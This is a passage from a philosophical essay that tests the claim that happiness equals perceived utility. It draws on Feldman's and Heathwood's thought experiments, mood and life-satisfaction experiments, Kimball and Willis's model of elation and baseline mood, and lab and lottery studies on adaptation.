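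A requirement that Ines bring her happiness into line with her judgement makes sense only if the two can differ, and if they can differ, they are not the same state. A defender could still claim that happiness and judgement always agree in people who meet the requirement, but if meeting it just means that the two agree, the claim is true by definition.

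## Moods that change while beliefs and values do not

Ines's feelings stayed the same when she changed her mind about dams, but feelings can also change while beliefs and values stay the same. Feldman describes Susan, a philosophy graduate student who has been gloomy since childhood. She wants to write a brilliant dissertation, publish in major journals and get a job at Stanford, and she is confident that she will do none of these. Her counsellor first tries to make her more optimistic. This fails, perhaps because she has excellent evidence that her abilities are modest. He then tries to make her care less about journals and jobs, which also fails. Finally he prescribes a drug that acts directly on mood. Susan still wants the same things and still expects not to get them, but she cheers up and is at times fairly chipper.

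Suppose she wants each of the three things to degree 10 and believes in each to degree −0.8. Davis's formula gives −24 when she thinks about them, both before and after she takes the drug. The identity has the same problem, since neither F nor O(W) seems to have changed.

Davis considered a case like this in 1981 and replied that someone in a good mood sees things "in a rosy light" and more or less automatically wants some of them, such as the weather or the flowers, to be as they are. Susan would believe that these new desires were satisfied, so they would add to her sum. Feldman answers that Susan's mood might improve without her thinking anything new.

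Davis is probably right about many people in good moods. But his reply has to hold for every moment of Susan's good mood, including any in which she is thinking only about the job she won't get. It also seems to make the mood a cause of the desires, since she likes the flowers because she is in a good mood. The formula is supposed to be an account of what a good mood consists in, so the mood can't exist first and then produce the desires.

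A better reply is that F can depend on Susan's own feelings, so her mood gives her something new to be happy about. If a pleasant mood is worth 30 to her, her total rises from −24 to 6. But this works only if the mood is distinct from her happiness. Otherwise, we are back to the equation H = G + kH, where G is the value of everything else. With G at −24 and k at 0.5, H is −48 both the day before she takes the drug and the day after. So the defender has to separate Susan's cheerfulness from the happiness she gets from noticing it, although most people would say the cheerfulness is her happiness. The economists Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, have less trouble here because they treat baseline mood as a component of happiness distinct from utility.

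### The beer lover

Another of Feldman's characters once drank a beer with a weird and wonderful taste and spent years looking for it. When he finally finds it, it tastes just as it did, but he no longer enjoys it and is disappointed. Davis's formula implies that he is happy, because he wanted to taste the beer again, is certain that he is tasting it, and is thinking about nothing else.

Heathwood's theory doesn't imply that the man is happy, because it excludes desires for one's own sensations, and a taste is a sensation. But Heathwood noticed that replacing the taste with something other than a sensation would restore the objection, so he introduced Annika, who was soon bored by the sport she had longed to see again.

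Heathwood goes through her case moment by moment and finds that her happiness begins when she sees that the sport is on and ends when she stops wanting to watch. To refute the theory, Feldman would need a moment in between when she still wanted to be watching, knew that she was, and was not happy about it. Heathwood sees no reason to think there is one.

His own story suggests there might be. Annika gives the game some more time after realising that she isn't really liking it, so presumably she still wants to watch it. Heathwood could reply that she only wants to find out whether it gets better, and that this desire is cold. But like the reply he could give about Barbara, who was too depressed to enjoy the same sport, this relies on a lack of pleasure to show that the desire is cold.

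The identity can handle the beer lover differently. All those years he probably wanted to enjoy the taste, and he now perceives a world in which he tastes the beer without enjoying it. F can rank this world well below the one he hoped for, so the identity predicts his disappointment. But on this account he ranks the world lower because he isn't enjoying the beer, so the ranking doesn't explain his lack of enjoyment.

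### Happiness about nothing in particular

Susan's cheerfulness may not be about anything. This would be a problem for any theory based on desire, since every desire is for something.

In his *Confessions*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau remembered a time when he was happy whether he was walking, reading, gardening or doing nothing, and happy both when he saw Madame de Warens and when he left her. He wrote that his happiness had no particular object and never left him. Heathwood answers that its object may have kept changing to whatever Rousseau was doing or thinking about at the time.

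Some readers will insist that they sometimes just feel happy. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, for example, suggests that there may be "mere feelings of happiness" that are not about anything. Heathwood offers an argument against this:

1. Occurrent happiness feels good.
2. Nobody can have an experience that feels good without having a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards something at that time.
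3. So nobody can be happy without having a favourable attitude towards something.
4. If happiness could lack an object, a person could be happy without having a favourable attitude towards anything.
5. So happiness cannot lack an object.

To support step 2, he imagines someone who claims to feel good but neither likes nor wants the feeling and is indifferent to everything else. This hardly makes sense.

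Step 4 is weaker. A feeling may be about nothing even if everyone who has it likes it. Heathwood himself holds that an itch is a sensation and so is not about anything, but people with an itch generally want it to stop. Fantl could accept that happy people always like something, even if it is only the way they feel, and still hold that the happiness itself is not about anything.

Heathwood comes close to granting this. He suggests that there may be a general kind of mood that has no object, and that it feels good because the person wants to be feeling it. The mood is the object of that desire. He then has to explain why a desire for one's own mood counts towards happiness when a desire for the taste of a cracker doesn't. He answers that sensations have a location, or seem to, and moods don't. If we accept this, his theory can count Susan as happy, because she wants to feel the way the drug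 makes her feel. But then it is hard to see why we didn't just mean the mood when we called her happy.

*Mood and Wellbeing* takes a different view, that a mood does have an object, which is everything in general and nothing in particular. Its author, Kriegel, follows William Seager, who observed that to a depressed person everything seems worthless, pointless or dull. Moods are also easy to miss, because they last for hours and stay in the background. The first time Kriegel smoked opium, it removed his anxiety so suddenly that he was stunned to discover how anxious he had been. His case is real and somewhat like Susan's, although the opium may have changed his thoughts too.

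If moods are about everything, they seem to fit the identity, because F evaluates everything at once. Suppose the drug makes every possible world seem 30 better to Susan, whether or not she gets the job in it. This only shifts F's zero point, so she would make the same choices as before. A depression that made everything matter half as much would also leave her choices unchanged. A perfectly general mood would therefore change how happy a person was without changing their preferences.

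Real moods affect rewards and effort less evenly. Depressed people often give up things they used to think were worth the effort, which suggests that the rewards have shrunk for them more than the effort has. To that extent their preferences have changed, and the identity could explain part of the change in their happiness.

### Feeling happy and being in a happy condition

According to Haybron's emotional state theory, happiness includes a person's tendencies towards certain moods as well as the moods themselves, so it is more than having a certain kind of experience. Happy people are prone to take more pleasure in things and to see them in a more positive light. On this theory, if the drug changes how Susan tends to feel, she is happier, whatever she believes about Stanford. If it cheers her for one afternoon but leaves her as prone to gloom as ever, she may not be happy, even though she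 feels happy that afternoon.

Heathwood suspects that he and Haybron are describing different things. As evidence, he quotes Haybron's statement that his subject is not "the acute emotion or mood of feeling happy" but happiness in a long-term sense. Heathwood wants to explain that feeling. He thinks Haybron may mean a person's disposition to be happy, the predominance of happiness over some period, or a combination of the two.

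Kriegel's view of happiness gives some support to this suspicion. He thinks people mainly use the word to mean a lasting condition in which good moods predominate. He remembers six months in Oxford as happy because he was so often serene or content, though he can't recall a single amazing meal or achievement from that time. He finds it odd to say that someone was happy last Monday from noon to quarter past. But he allows that "happy" can also describe a short-term emotion, which he calls joy. That accounts for John Peck's remark that he was happy for a minute, which nobody would misunderstand.

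The two theories may still conflict, because Heathwood believes that dispositional happiness is just a tendency to feel happy, and Haybron could reject this. But the dispute doesn't help defend the identity against Susan's case. Someone who says that the identity is only about momentary happiness, and so doesn't cover her improved condition, still has to explain the moments when she feels chipper.

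### A soundproof room and a rainy day

Davis's remark about the rosy light is also a hypothesis that good moods change how people evaluate things. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They later described the setup of the experiments in *Mood as Information* (2003).

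In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made students feel elated, and told the rest nothing about it. Each student wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their life, supposedly to fill the time before a test of their memory for sound, and then rated how satisfied they were with their life. Those who had described a sad event gave lower ratings, unless they could blame the room for how they felt.

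In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. This difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked, as an aside, what the weather was like. In both experiments, drawing attention to the source of the mood mattered only when the mood was bad.

To explain this, Schwarz and Clore propose that people answer a hard question about their lives by asking themselves how they feel. They then mistake the rain's effect on their mood for a reaction to their lives, unless something reminds them of the rain. If this is right, a question about the weather improved people's evaluations while it was still raining. The reminder presumably did not cheer them up, so their evaluations changed while their moods stayed the same. That would count against the identity, though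 not decisively, because a person's own life is only part of what F covers.

The experiments were small, however. Some callers said nothing about the weather, some asked about it casually, and some announced that they were studying its effect on mood. With two kinds of weather, that made six groups averaging 14 people each. A much larger study by Feddersen and colleagues found nothing like the original effect. Some critics objected that its participants were too varied for an effect to show. The research-methods blog Data Colada replies that their life satisfaction ratings varied slightly less than those in the original experiment (a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with about 1.69).

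Other large studies have found small effects. In *Can sunshine make you happier?*, Dolan (2025) describes an analysis by Liu, Zhang and Zhao of interviews with nearly 30,000 people in China between 2010 and 2018. People reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview made no difference, which suggests that sunny places or seasons don't fully explain the link. *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a similar finding from Germany.

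These studies can't show how much mood affects evaluation, because the weather has so little effect on mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 10 million Facebook users in which bad weather reduced positive posts by only about 1 percent. Changing people's moods directly is more informative. The experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* put most participants in a good or bad mood, but this had little or no effect on their reports about their work, health and personality. There were some signs of an effect on job satisfaction, but with so many statistical tests, these may have been due to chance.

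Pleasant surroundings can evidently improve people's moods while lowering their opinion of some things they care about. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which participants spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The pleasant room put them in a better mood and made them rate their lives more highly overall, but it also made them less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because their dormitories looked worse by comparison.

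### Asking about dates first

Related experiments changed what people had in mind. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), Schwarz and Strack describe a study that asked students how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. When the question about life came first, the answers were hardly related, with a correlation of −0.12. When the question about dating came first, the correlation was 0.66. In a similar study, the correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life rose from 0.32 to 0.67 when the question about marriage came first.

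The earlier question probably made people think about their love lives and give them more weight when rating their lives as a whole. When other participants answered questions about their jobs and leisure as well as their marriages before rating their lives, the correlation with marriage was only 0.46. The correlations also dropped, to 0.15 for dating and 0.18 for marriage, when the interviewer announced that two questions about well-being were coming, even though the specific question still came first. People apparently took the general question to mean "apart from what you have just told me".

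This last result shows that answers can change because people interpret the question differently, so we can't conclude that a student with no dates became unhappier when the interviewer mentioned dating. If students did feel worse, this would fit Davis's theory, which counts only what a person is thinking about. It would not fit a version of the identity in which O(W) includes everything a person believes, since the students already knew about their love lives.

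Question order may also rarely affect answers outside such experiments. In *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on the blog Replication Index, a critic argues that Schwarz and Strack's evidence is weak and selectively cited. When researchers later asked people about life satisfaction more than once in the same interview, the questions in between had only small effects on the final answer. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* adds that people's ratings are fairly stable over time, which would be surprising if they depended mainly on whatever had just come to mind.

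### When a mood changes what people believe or want

Feldman stipulates that Susan's beliefs stay the same, but real moods may change people's beliefs. *The temperature effect on perceived income* suggests that hot weather puts people in a worse mood, which brings unpleasant experiences to mind and makes them more pessimistic about their own income. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since heat may also affect how well people think.

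*Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* tests a similar idea in the laboratory. Participants judged ambiguous cues that they could take as signs of punishment. Participants whom the experimenters had made sad found the cues less pleasant than those in a neutral mood did, and participants who found the cues less pleasant were more inclined to take an ambiguous one as a sign of punishment. The same pattern appeared in people who were already feeling depressed. The experimenters did not control how pleasant each person found the cues, so we can't be sure that finding them less pleasant caused the gloomier judgements. If it did, people's feelings about the cues affected their beliefs about them.

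Suppose Susan's drug works like this, raising her degree of belief in each of her three hopes from −0.8 to 0.2. Davis's sum goes from −24 to 6, and she is cheerful. Anyone who measured her mood and beliefs a month later would find that they agreed, as the identity predicts. The result would be similar if, as Davis supposed, her beliefs stayed the same and the drug made her fonder of the weather and the flowers, except that F would have changed instead of O.

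If Susan became more hopeful because she was already cheerful, her cheerfulness can't consist in her new evaluation of her prospects, because it came first. To establish the order, researchers would have to measure her mood, expectations and desires several times from her first dose of the drug onwards. If her expectations or desires changed before her mood, Davis could say that the drug had cheered her up by changing how she evaluated things, though the delay would still show that her mood and her evaluation were different states. If all three changed together, happiness could still be identical to the evaluation. But if her mood improved first, she would have been happier for a while without evaluating her world any more favourably, and the later agreement between mood and evaluation would show only that her evaluation had adjusted to her mood.

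## Whether happiness follows how good things seem or news that they are better

The woman whose brother had an operation was overjoyed when the surgeon phoned. Suppose her brother recovers fully. Six months later she still believes he is well, and she would still give up almost anything to keep him that way. F(O(W)) is as high as it was during the phone call, so the identity implies she is as happy as she was then. But she probably feels much as she did before he fell ill.

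According to a rival view, happiness responds to news that the world is better than one thought, and fades as the news gets old. Both views predict her joy at three o'clock, but their predictions differ for the months that follow.

### Elation and baseline mood

Kimball and Willis develop the rival view in economic terms. They define utility as the extent to which people get what they want, as shown by their choices, and happiness as how positive people's feelings are at a given time. They divide happiness into elation, which is a response to recent news, and baseline mood, which is everything else, including any lasting or predictable part. They quote the zoologist Desmond Morris, who described happiness as "the sensation we experience when life suddenly gets better" and used the word "contentment" for the mood of someone whose life is good. Kimball and Willis count both as happiness.

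They compare baseline mood to health. Baseline mood depends on things like genes, sleep, exercise, medication, time with friends, social rank and how pleasant the person's current activity is. People want a good baseline mood and will pay for therapy to get it, but they want other things too, and they may not know what would improve their mood. Susan's drug fits this account easily, because it raises her baseline mood without giving her any news.

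The rest of the theory needs a few symbols. Flow utility, U, is how well things are going at a particular time by the person's own standards, and baseline mood is one of the things it depends on. Lifetime utility, v, adds expected future flow utility to the present amount:

v(t) = U(t) + β × E[v(t+1)]

E[…] is the person's expectation, and β is a number slightly below 1 that makes later periods count a little less. The news at time t, written ι(t), is the difference between lifetime utility now and what the person expected it to be one period earlier:

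ι(t) = v(t) − E[v(t)], with the expectation formed at t − 1

In the simplest version of the theory, happiness is baseline mood M plus a weighted sum of recent news:

H(t) = M(t) + a₀ι(t) + a₁ι(t−1) + a₂ι(t−2) + …

The weights are positive and get smaller as the news gets older.

If F ranks whole histories by adding up discounted flow utility, then the news, ι(t), is the amount by which the latest information changed F(O(W)), apart from a discount factor. So elation depends on recent changes in F(O(W)), not on its level.

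Suppose Teresa inherits a house from a great-aunt she hardly knew. The numbers here are illustrative, since Kimball and Willis do not estimate how fast elation fades. Before the lawyer's letter arrives, her flow utility is 1 a week and she expects it to stay there, so with β = 0.99 her lifetime utility is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The house raises her flow utility to 1.1 for good. Her lifetime utility rises to 110 when she gets the letter, so the size of the news is 10. Her baseline mood stays at 5. News has a weight of 0.4 in the week it arrives, and the weight halves each week after that. The last column gives the identity's predictions, scaled to match the theory before the letter and in the week it arrives.

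| Week | Lifetime utility | News | Happiness, if it follows news | Happiness, if it follows perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 110 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 110 | 0 | 5.03 | 9 |

By the second week Teresa's lifetime utility is exactly what she expects it to be, so there is no more news. She values the house as much as ever, but after two months her happiness is almost back where it started.

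If she had thought beforehand that she had an even chance of inheriting, her lifetime utility would have been 105. The letter would then have brought news of 5 and raised her happiness by 2 instead of 4. The identity also implies a smaller jump, but it implies that she ends up equally happy whatever she used to expect. Kimball and Willis instead take it as an axiom that, for a given lifetime utility now, people are less happy the higher their lifetime utility was in the past.

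Kimball and Willis's theory can explain why the identity seemed obvious to the reader in the LessWrong thread, who compared worlds by imagining how happy each would make them. From any one starting point, the world a person values more is also the better news. Kimball and Willis prove that if people have accurate expectations and perfect memories, and cannot control their baseline mood, then the choice that makes them happiest now also gives them the highest lifetime utility. Their past expectations are already fixed, so they cannot affect the comparison. The reader's second premise, that learning of an improvement always makes an agent happier, can therefore be true while the identity is false.

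People may also value elation for its own sake. Lifetime utility then depends partly on news about itself, a circularity like the one in H = G + kH. Kimball and Willis show that this causes no problem if the weights on news add up to less than 1, much as k had to be below 1. Future news is expected to average zero, and past news can't be changed, so valuing elation magnifies the differences between options without changing which is best.

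In what Kimball and Willis call a toy model, elation lasts as long as the mind needs to process the news. If Teresa can process 2 units of good news a day, 10 units give her five days of elation, and 20 units give her ten days at the same strength. On the first day she would be equally happy about either, so her happiness then would not rank the two worlds correctly. Kimball and Willis say a more realistic model might have bigger news produce stronger elation. They also assume that bad news takes longer to process than good news of the same size.

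The theory's weak point is baseline mood, which includes everything that lasts, so Kimball and Willis could explain any failure to adapt by saying that baseline mood had changed. They propose a test of the other half of the theory. Researchers could ask people to choose between A and B, and to predict how happy they would feel immediately after hearing that A or B had happened without any action on their part. The theory predicts that the two answers will always agree. The identity predicts this too, so the test could refute both theories but not decide between them.

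### Pleasure as a sense of improvement

The philosopher Schroeder reached a similar view by treating pleasure as a kind of perception. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (2001), he argues that pleasure represents something, as vision does. Pleasure, he claims, represents a change for the better in how far a person's intrinsic desires (desires for things wanted for their own sake) are satisfied overall. In *Unexpected pleasure*, he argues that the capacity to feel pleased or displeased is literally a sense, and that it works somewhat independently of the rest of the mind, as other senses do. This could explain why Ines was delighted to hear about a second dam that she thought made the world worse. Her pleasure would persist despite her judgement, just as the pencil still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

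Under both theories, feelings are a guide to what people want. Schroeder mentions a trick, which he credits to the philosopher William Lycan, for someone who can't decide between two options. They assign each option to one side of a coin, toss it, and notice whether the result pleases them. Similarly, either Kimball or Willis watched a daughter open letters from the colleges she had applied to, and concluded from her delight that she really did prefer the more expensive college.

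An improvement can only be measured against a baseline. In 2001, Schroeder had no firm view about the baseline but suggested an average over "the not-too-recent, not-too-distant past". According to a review of his later book, *Three Faces of Desire*, pleasure represents an increase above what the person expected. Suppose someone has known for a month that her promotion will take effect on Friday. On Friday, her desires are better satisfied than they were on average over the past year, but no better than she expected, so only the first baseline counts the day as an improvement.

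Both the status quo and expectations may serve as baselines for happiness. *Happiness Dynamics, Reference Dependence, and Motivated Beliefs in U.S. Presidential Elections* analyses happiness reports from people surveyed over four elections. Their happiness responded both to how the result differed from the political status quo, meaning the party already in the White House, and to how it differed from the result they expected. People then adapted, as in earlier research.

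The reviewer of Schroeder's book objects that some pleasures are fully expected, and that a pleasantly relaxed mood doesn't seem to represent an improvement in anything. A man who has a hot bath every Sunday evening knows what is coming and still enjoys it. Kimball and Willis can attribute this to baseline mood, but Schroeder believes that all pleasure is of a single kind, so he can't treat the bath as an exception. He could call it an illusion of improvement, as he does with the pleasure of imagining or remembering something. But he would then need to explain why the man has the same illusion every Sunday and never learns to see through it. The objection counts against the claim that all pleasure tracks change, but less against the more modest claim that much of it does.

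### Gambling for small prizes

Laboratory gambles allow much more precise tests, because experimenters know what each participant could have won and how likely it was. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while they made 150 choices. Each choice was between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and the largest prizes were £3. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers found that this equation fitted the answers best:

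Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over all the trials j up to the present one. CR is the certain amount, if the participant took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the average value of the gamble, and RPE, the "reward prediction error", is what they got minus EV. The number γ determines how fast the influence of earlier trials fades. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had only about 8 percent of the effect of £1 received just now. On average, the equation accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a participant's ratings.

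The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂, so the same result can lower happiness after one gamble and raise it after another. Suppose someone gambles on winning £2 or nothing, which has an average value of £1, and gets nothing. The prediction error is −1, so the trial's contribution to happiness is w₂ − w₃, which is negative. If the gamble was between losing £2 and losing nothing, its average value was −£1. Getting £0 is a prediction error of +1, so the contribution is w₃ − w₂, which is positive.

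Participants started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but they did not become happier. Their average rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet successive ratings typically differed by about 17 points, even though single prizes were smaller than £8.51. If winning £2 noticeably improves the world as a participant sees it, being £8 richer should improve it more. This counts against defending the identity by saying that F(O(W)) hardly changed because £8.51 is trivial compared with everything else a person values.

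Participants may have lost track of their winnings. In a second experiment, with 22 people, the current total stayed on the screen throughout. This time, people who earned more tended to show a bigger rise in happiness, but the results of the last ten trials were enough to explain this. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the total itself. A third experiment, with 21 people, hid the outcomes of about half the gambles. Participants were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher average value, even if they never learned how it turned out, so good prospects alone affected happiness.

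Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid players produced the same pattern. The researchers conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected rather than how well they are going. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT, which tracks replications.

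Participants in the laboratory may instead have compared what they got with what they could have got, without forming any expectation. The two outcomes were equally likely, so the average value was always exactly halfway between them, and either comparison could explain the results. Davis's theory could explain why comparing the two outcomes affects happiness, since someone who avoids losing £2 wanted not to lose it and now knows that they haven't.

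An experiment has to vary the odds to separate the two explanations. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, but participants had to learn from experience how likely each was to win. In one version of the game, the better car won 80 percent of the time throughout. In the other, the cars swapped odds every 20 races.

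In the first version, happiness averaged 64 after a win and 35 after a loss, and a win raised happiness more if the participant had thought it unlikely. This is evidence that expectations matter. But in the version where the odds kept changing, an equation that counted only wins and losses did as well as one that included expectations. Blain and Rutledge suggest that people may not have had strong expectations just after the odds changed.

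Their more surprising finding is that the size of the prize did little to explain happiness. Participants considered size when they chose, and often bet on the car less likely to win because its prize was bigger. A utility function based on their choices would therefore rank winning a big prize above winning a small one, but their happiness mostly depended on whether they had won. This counts against the identity if F represents choices. It is also a difficulty for Kimball and Willis, since a big prize is better news than a small one. Blain and Rutledge propose that happiness follows whatever helps people learn about their surroundings. The prizes varied at random, so participants could not learn from their size which car was more likely to win.

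Participants may also have enjoyed being right. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, happiness depended on both how much money people received and how skilfully they performed a task, even though skill earned them no extra money. A defender can fairly say that F should include the value people place on doing something well, but this does not explain why the size of the prize affected people's choices and hardly affected their happiness.

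These experiments are about feelings that last for a few minutes. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* extends the idea to moods, which it attributes to the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. If this is right, a run of small pleasant surprises could leave someone cheerful even when they aren't thinking about any of them, which might explain some moods that seem to be about nothing.

### From two weeks to twenty-two years

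The identity implied that news of a distant earthquake would make a contented man less happy. There is some evidence that such news does lower happiness, but only briefly. Kimball and Willis describe a pilot study of Americans in 2005, which Kimball carried out with Helen Levy, Fumio Ohtake and Yoshiro Tsutsui. Average happiness dipped in the week after Hurricane Katrina, and dipped almost as much in the week after an earthquake in Pakistan. Within two weeks of each disaster it had nearly recovered, though people presumably still thought the deaths were terrible.

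People also adapt to changes in their own lives. Kimball and Willis cite evidence that people adapt substantially to prison, serious burns and losing the use of limbs. The death of a husband or wife lowers happiness for longer, but the drop is smaller and shorter for people who knew the death was coming. This fits the idea that they had already received some of the bad news.

Kimball and Willis also rely on the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that average happiness in the United States had not risen over decades in which incomes rose dramatically. They argue that people are better off by their own standards but no happier. This is weaker evidence against the identity than the studies of adaptation, because it mostly compares different people, whose utility functions share no scale.

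Lotteries provide a better comparison, since chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won small ones or nothing. They fixed their main questions and methods in a public plan before seeing any answers.

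For every $100,000 people had won, their satisfaction with life was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small, but there was no evidence that it faded over the years. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimated effects were 0.016 standard deviations on happiness and 0.013 on a questionnaire about feelings during the past two weeks. Neither was clearly different from zero, and both were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction.

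Earlier research on Swedish players found that winners spent their winnings slowly and still had some of the money more than a decade later. So the winners had good reason to keep judging that their lives were better, and they did, but they felt little or no happier. This fits a theory in which people's evaluations of their lives follow the level of perceived value, while their feelings mostly do not.

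Lindqvist and colleagues did not ask the winners how they felt in the week they won, so the survey is not direct evidence that their happiness rose and then fell. The happiness question also began with "All things considered", which invites people to evaluate their lives as well as report their feelings, and answers to it had a correlation of 0.86 with life satisfaction. When the researchers left out prizes above $580,000, the difference between the effects on happiness and life satisfaction became smaller. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for a gap between evaluation and feeling than for any particular explanation of that gap.

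### New values and new standards

A defender could reply that Teresa's values have changed. Once she is used to owning a house, she may need one just to feel that things are all right. F(O(W)) would then have fallen back along with her happiness, so the identity would still hold.

This does save the view if her choices show the same change. Economists model this as habit formation, in which flow utility depends on C − θH, where C is current consumption and H is average past consumption. Suppose someone used to consuming 100 starts consuming 120 and stays there. If θ is 0.75, C − θH jumps from 25 to 45, then falls to 30 once the habit has caught up. The fraction of the gain that disappears is θ, here three quarters, so all of it disappears if θ is 1 and none if θ is 0.

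Kimball and Willis cite Joseph Lupton's estimates that θ is about 0.75 judging by how people invest, but close to 0 judging by how much they consume. Complete adaptation would require θ to be 1. They add that happiness adapts fast, and that the evidence from consumption makes a habit that forms as quickly unlikely. Changing values might therefore explain some adaptation, but probably not all of it. They also don't explain the recovery after Katrina well, since hardly anyone who felt normal again by mid-September would have turned down a chance to undo the hurricane.

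The defender could instead reply that Teresa ranks worlds as she did before, but her standard for neutral has risen. Happiness would then be F(O(W)) − c, where c is her standard at the time. Changing c doesn't affect her choices, so they can't be used to refute the defender. If nothing else limits c, the defender can set it to fit any report of happiness, and the identity no longer predicts anything. If a rule determines c, for example that it equals what she recently expected, the claim becomes testable again. But then happiness depends on how far things exceed expectations, which is the rival view.

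Kimball and Willis give an exact version of this manoeuvre. Let f(C) be the value of what a person consumes in one period, and suppose their happiness always equals the improvement since the last period, f(C now) − f(C before). If we call this improvement flow utility, happiness equals flow utility by definition. A person who maximised the sum of these improvements over an indefinite future would make the same choices as one who maximised the sum of f(C), because nobody can change what they have already consumed.

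The two functions differ in how they value a life's starting point. Kimball and Willis imagine parents who must put a newborn up for adoption, either in a world with today's living standards or in one with those of fifty years ago. They argue that today's world is the better choice. A function that registers only improvements can't represent this preference, because a child could see just as much improvement from a worse starting point. Redefining utility as improvement therefore keeps happiness equal to utility only by leaving out something people value.

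### When attention moves on

The last reply is that Teresa has stopped thinking about the house. If happiness depends only on what a person has in mind, as Davis and Heathwood hold, her happiness should fade as her thoughts turn to other things, even though her values and beliefs stay the same. This must be part of the explanation. Kimball and Willis suggest that after a year, people with expensive cars may enjoy driving no more than other people do, because driving has become automatic and they think about where they are going instead.

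They also discuss a study in which David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, though both groups expected a student like themselves to be more satisfied with things like the climate in California. Schkade and Kahneman argue that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are paying attention to. A student in Michigan who imagines living in California thinks about the sunshine, but a student who lives there usually has other things to think about.

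Even with this reply, we can test the identity by reminding people of what they have. If only her attention has changed, then whenever Teresa thinks about owning the house, she should be as happy as she was on the day of the letter. Most people would expect her to feel a little pleased at best. Lois felt nothing when she thought about not being eaten by a dinosaur, which she had always taken for granted. The gamblers who could always see their total did not become steadily happier as it grew, although some may have stopped looking at it.

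The defender could add that a thought makes someone happy only while it is fresh, so Teresa would be happy because she is thinking about something good that she learned recently. This is plausible, but it makes her happiness depend on when she learned about the house as well as on how good the world now seems to her. Two people with the same values, beliefs and thoughts could then differ in happiness because one heard the news this morning and the other heard it last year.

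## Choosing an option expected to bring less happiness

In the betting game with racing cars, people often backed the less likely winner because its prize was bigger, even though the size of a prize had little effect on how happy they felt when they won. They may not have known this about themselves. Someone who knowingly chooses an option that will make them less happy is harder to reconcile with the identity between happiness and utility.

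Suppose Rosa is choosing between two jobs and, whichever she takes, will know everything about the result that matters to her. The world she perceives will then match the real one in every respect she cares about, so the identity implies that her happiness will equal F(W), and that she will be happier with the job that leads to the world she ranks higher. If she ranks the world with job A higher but would be happier with job B, the identity is false.

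The options have to be fairly ordinary. One participant in the LessWrong thread *My main problem with utilitarianism* did not want to become a "wirehead", someone with a wire in their brain that stimulates pleasure directly, even though they thought it would obviously make them much happier. This example adds little to Susan's case, because the wire, like her drug, would change how they felt without improving the world they perceived. The wire might also leave them unable to think about what they had given up.

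Even with ordinary options, a choice is evidence against the identity only if it shows how the person ranks the outcomes. Nicko lit a cigarette he was ashamed of wanting, so his choice is weak evidence of his considered values. The person must also be able to forecast their own happiness, or we must measure it afterwards. We also have to measure it over the right period. If F ranks whole histories and Rosa knows how hers will go, the identity implies that she will be happier with job A at every moment. If a defender instead gives each moment its own value and adds the values up, she could be less happy with job A in some months, but her total happiness would still have to be higher.

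### Decision utility and experienced utility

Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasure and pain determine both what we do and what we ought to do. Economists later used the word "utility" for whatever people's choices reveal. Kahneman called this decision utility, and he wanted to bring back Bentham's notion alongside it as experienced utility.

Daniel Kahneman thinks that when people's choices don't maximize their happiness, it is largely because they misjudge their own feelings. In a lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, he argued that people choose based on how they remember past experiences, and that how long an experience lasted has almost no effect on how they remember it. People are also bad at predicting how their tastes will change. Kahneman and Jackie Snell paid participants to eat their favourite ice cream every day for a week while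 listening to music, and asked them to predict how much they would enjoy it the next day and at the end of the week. Some came to crave the ice cream and others got tired of it, but they showed no ability to predict which would happen to them.

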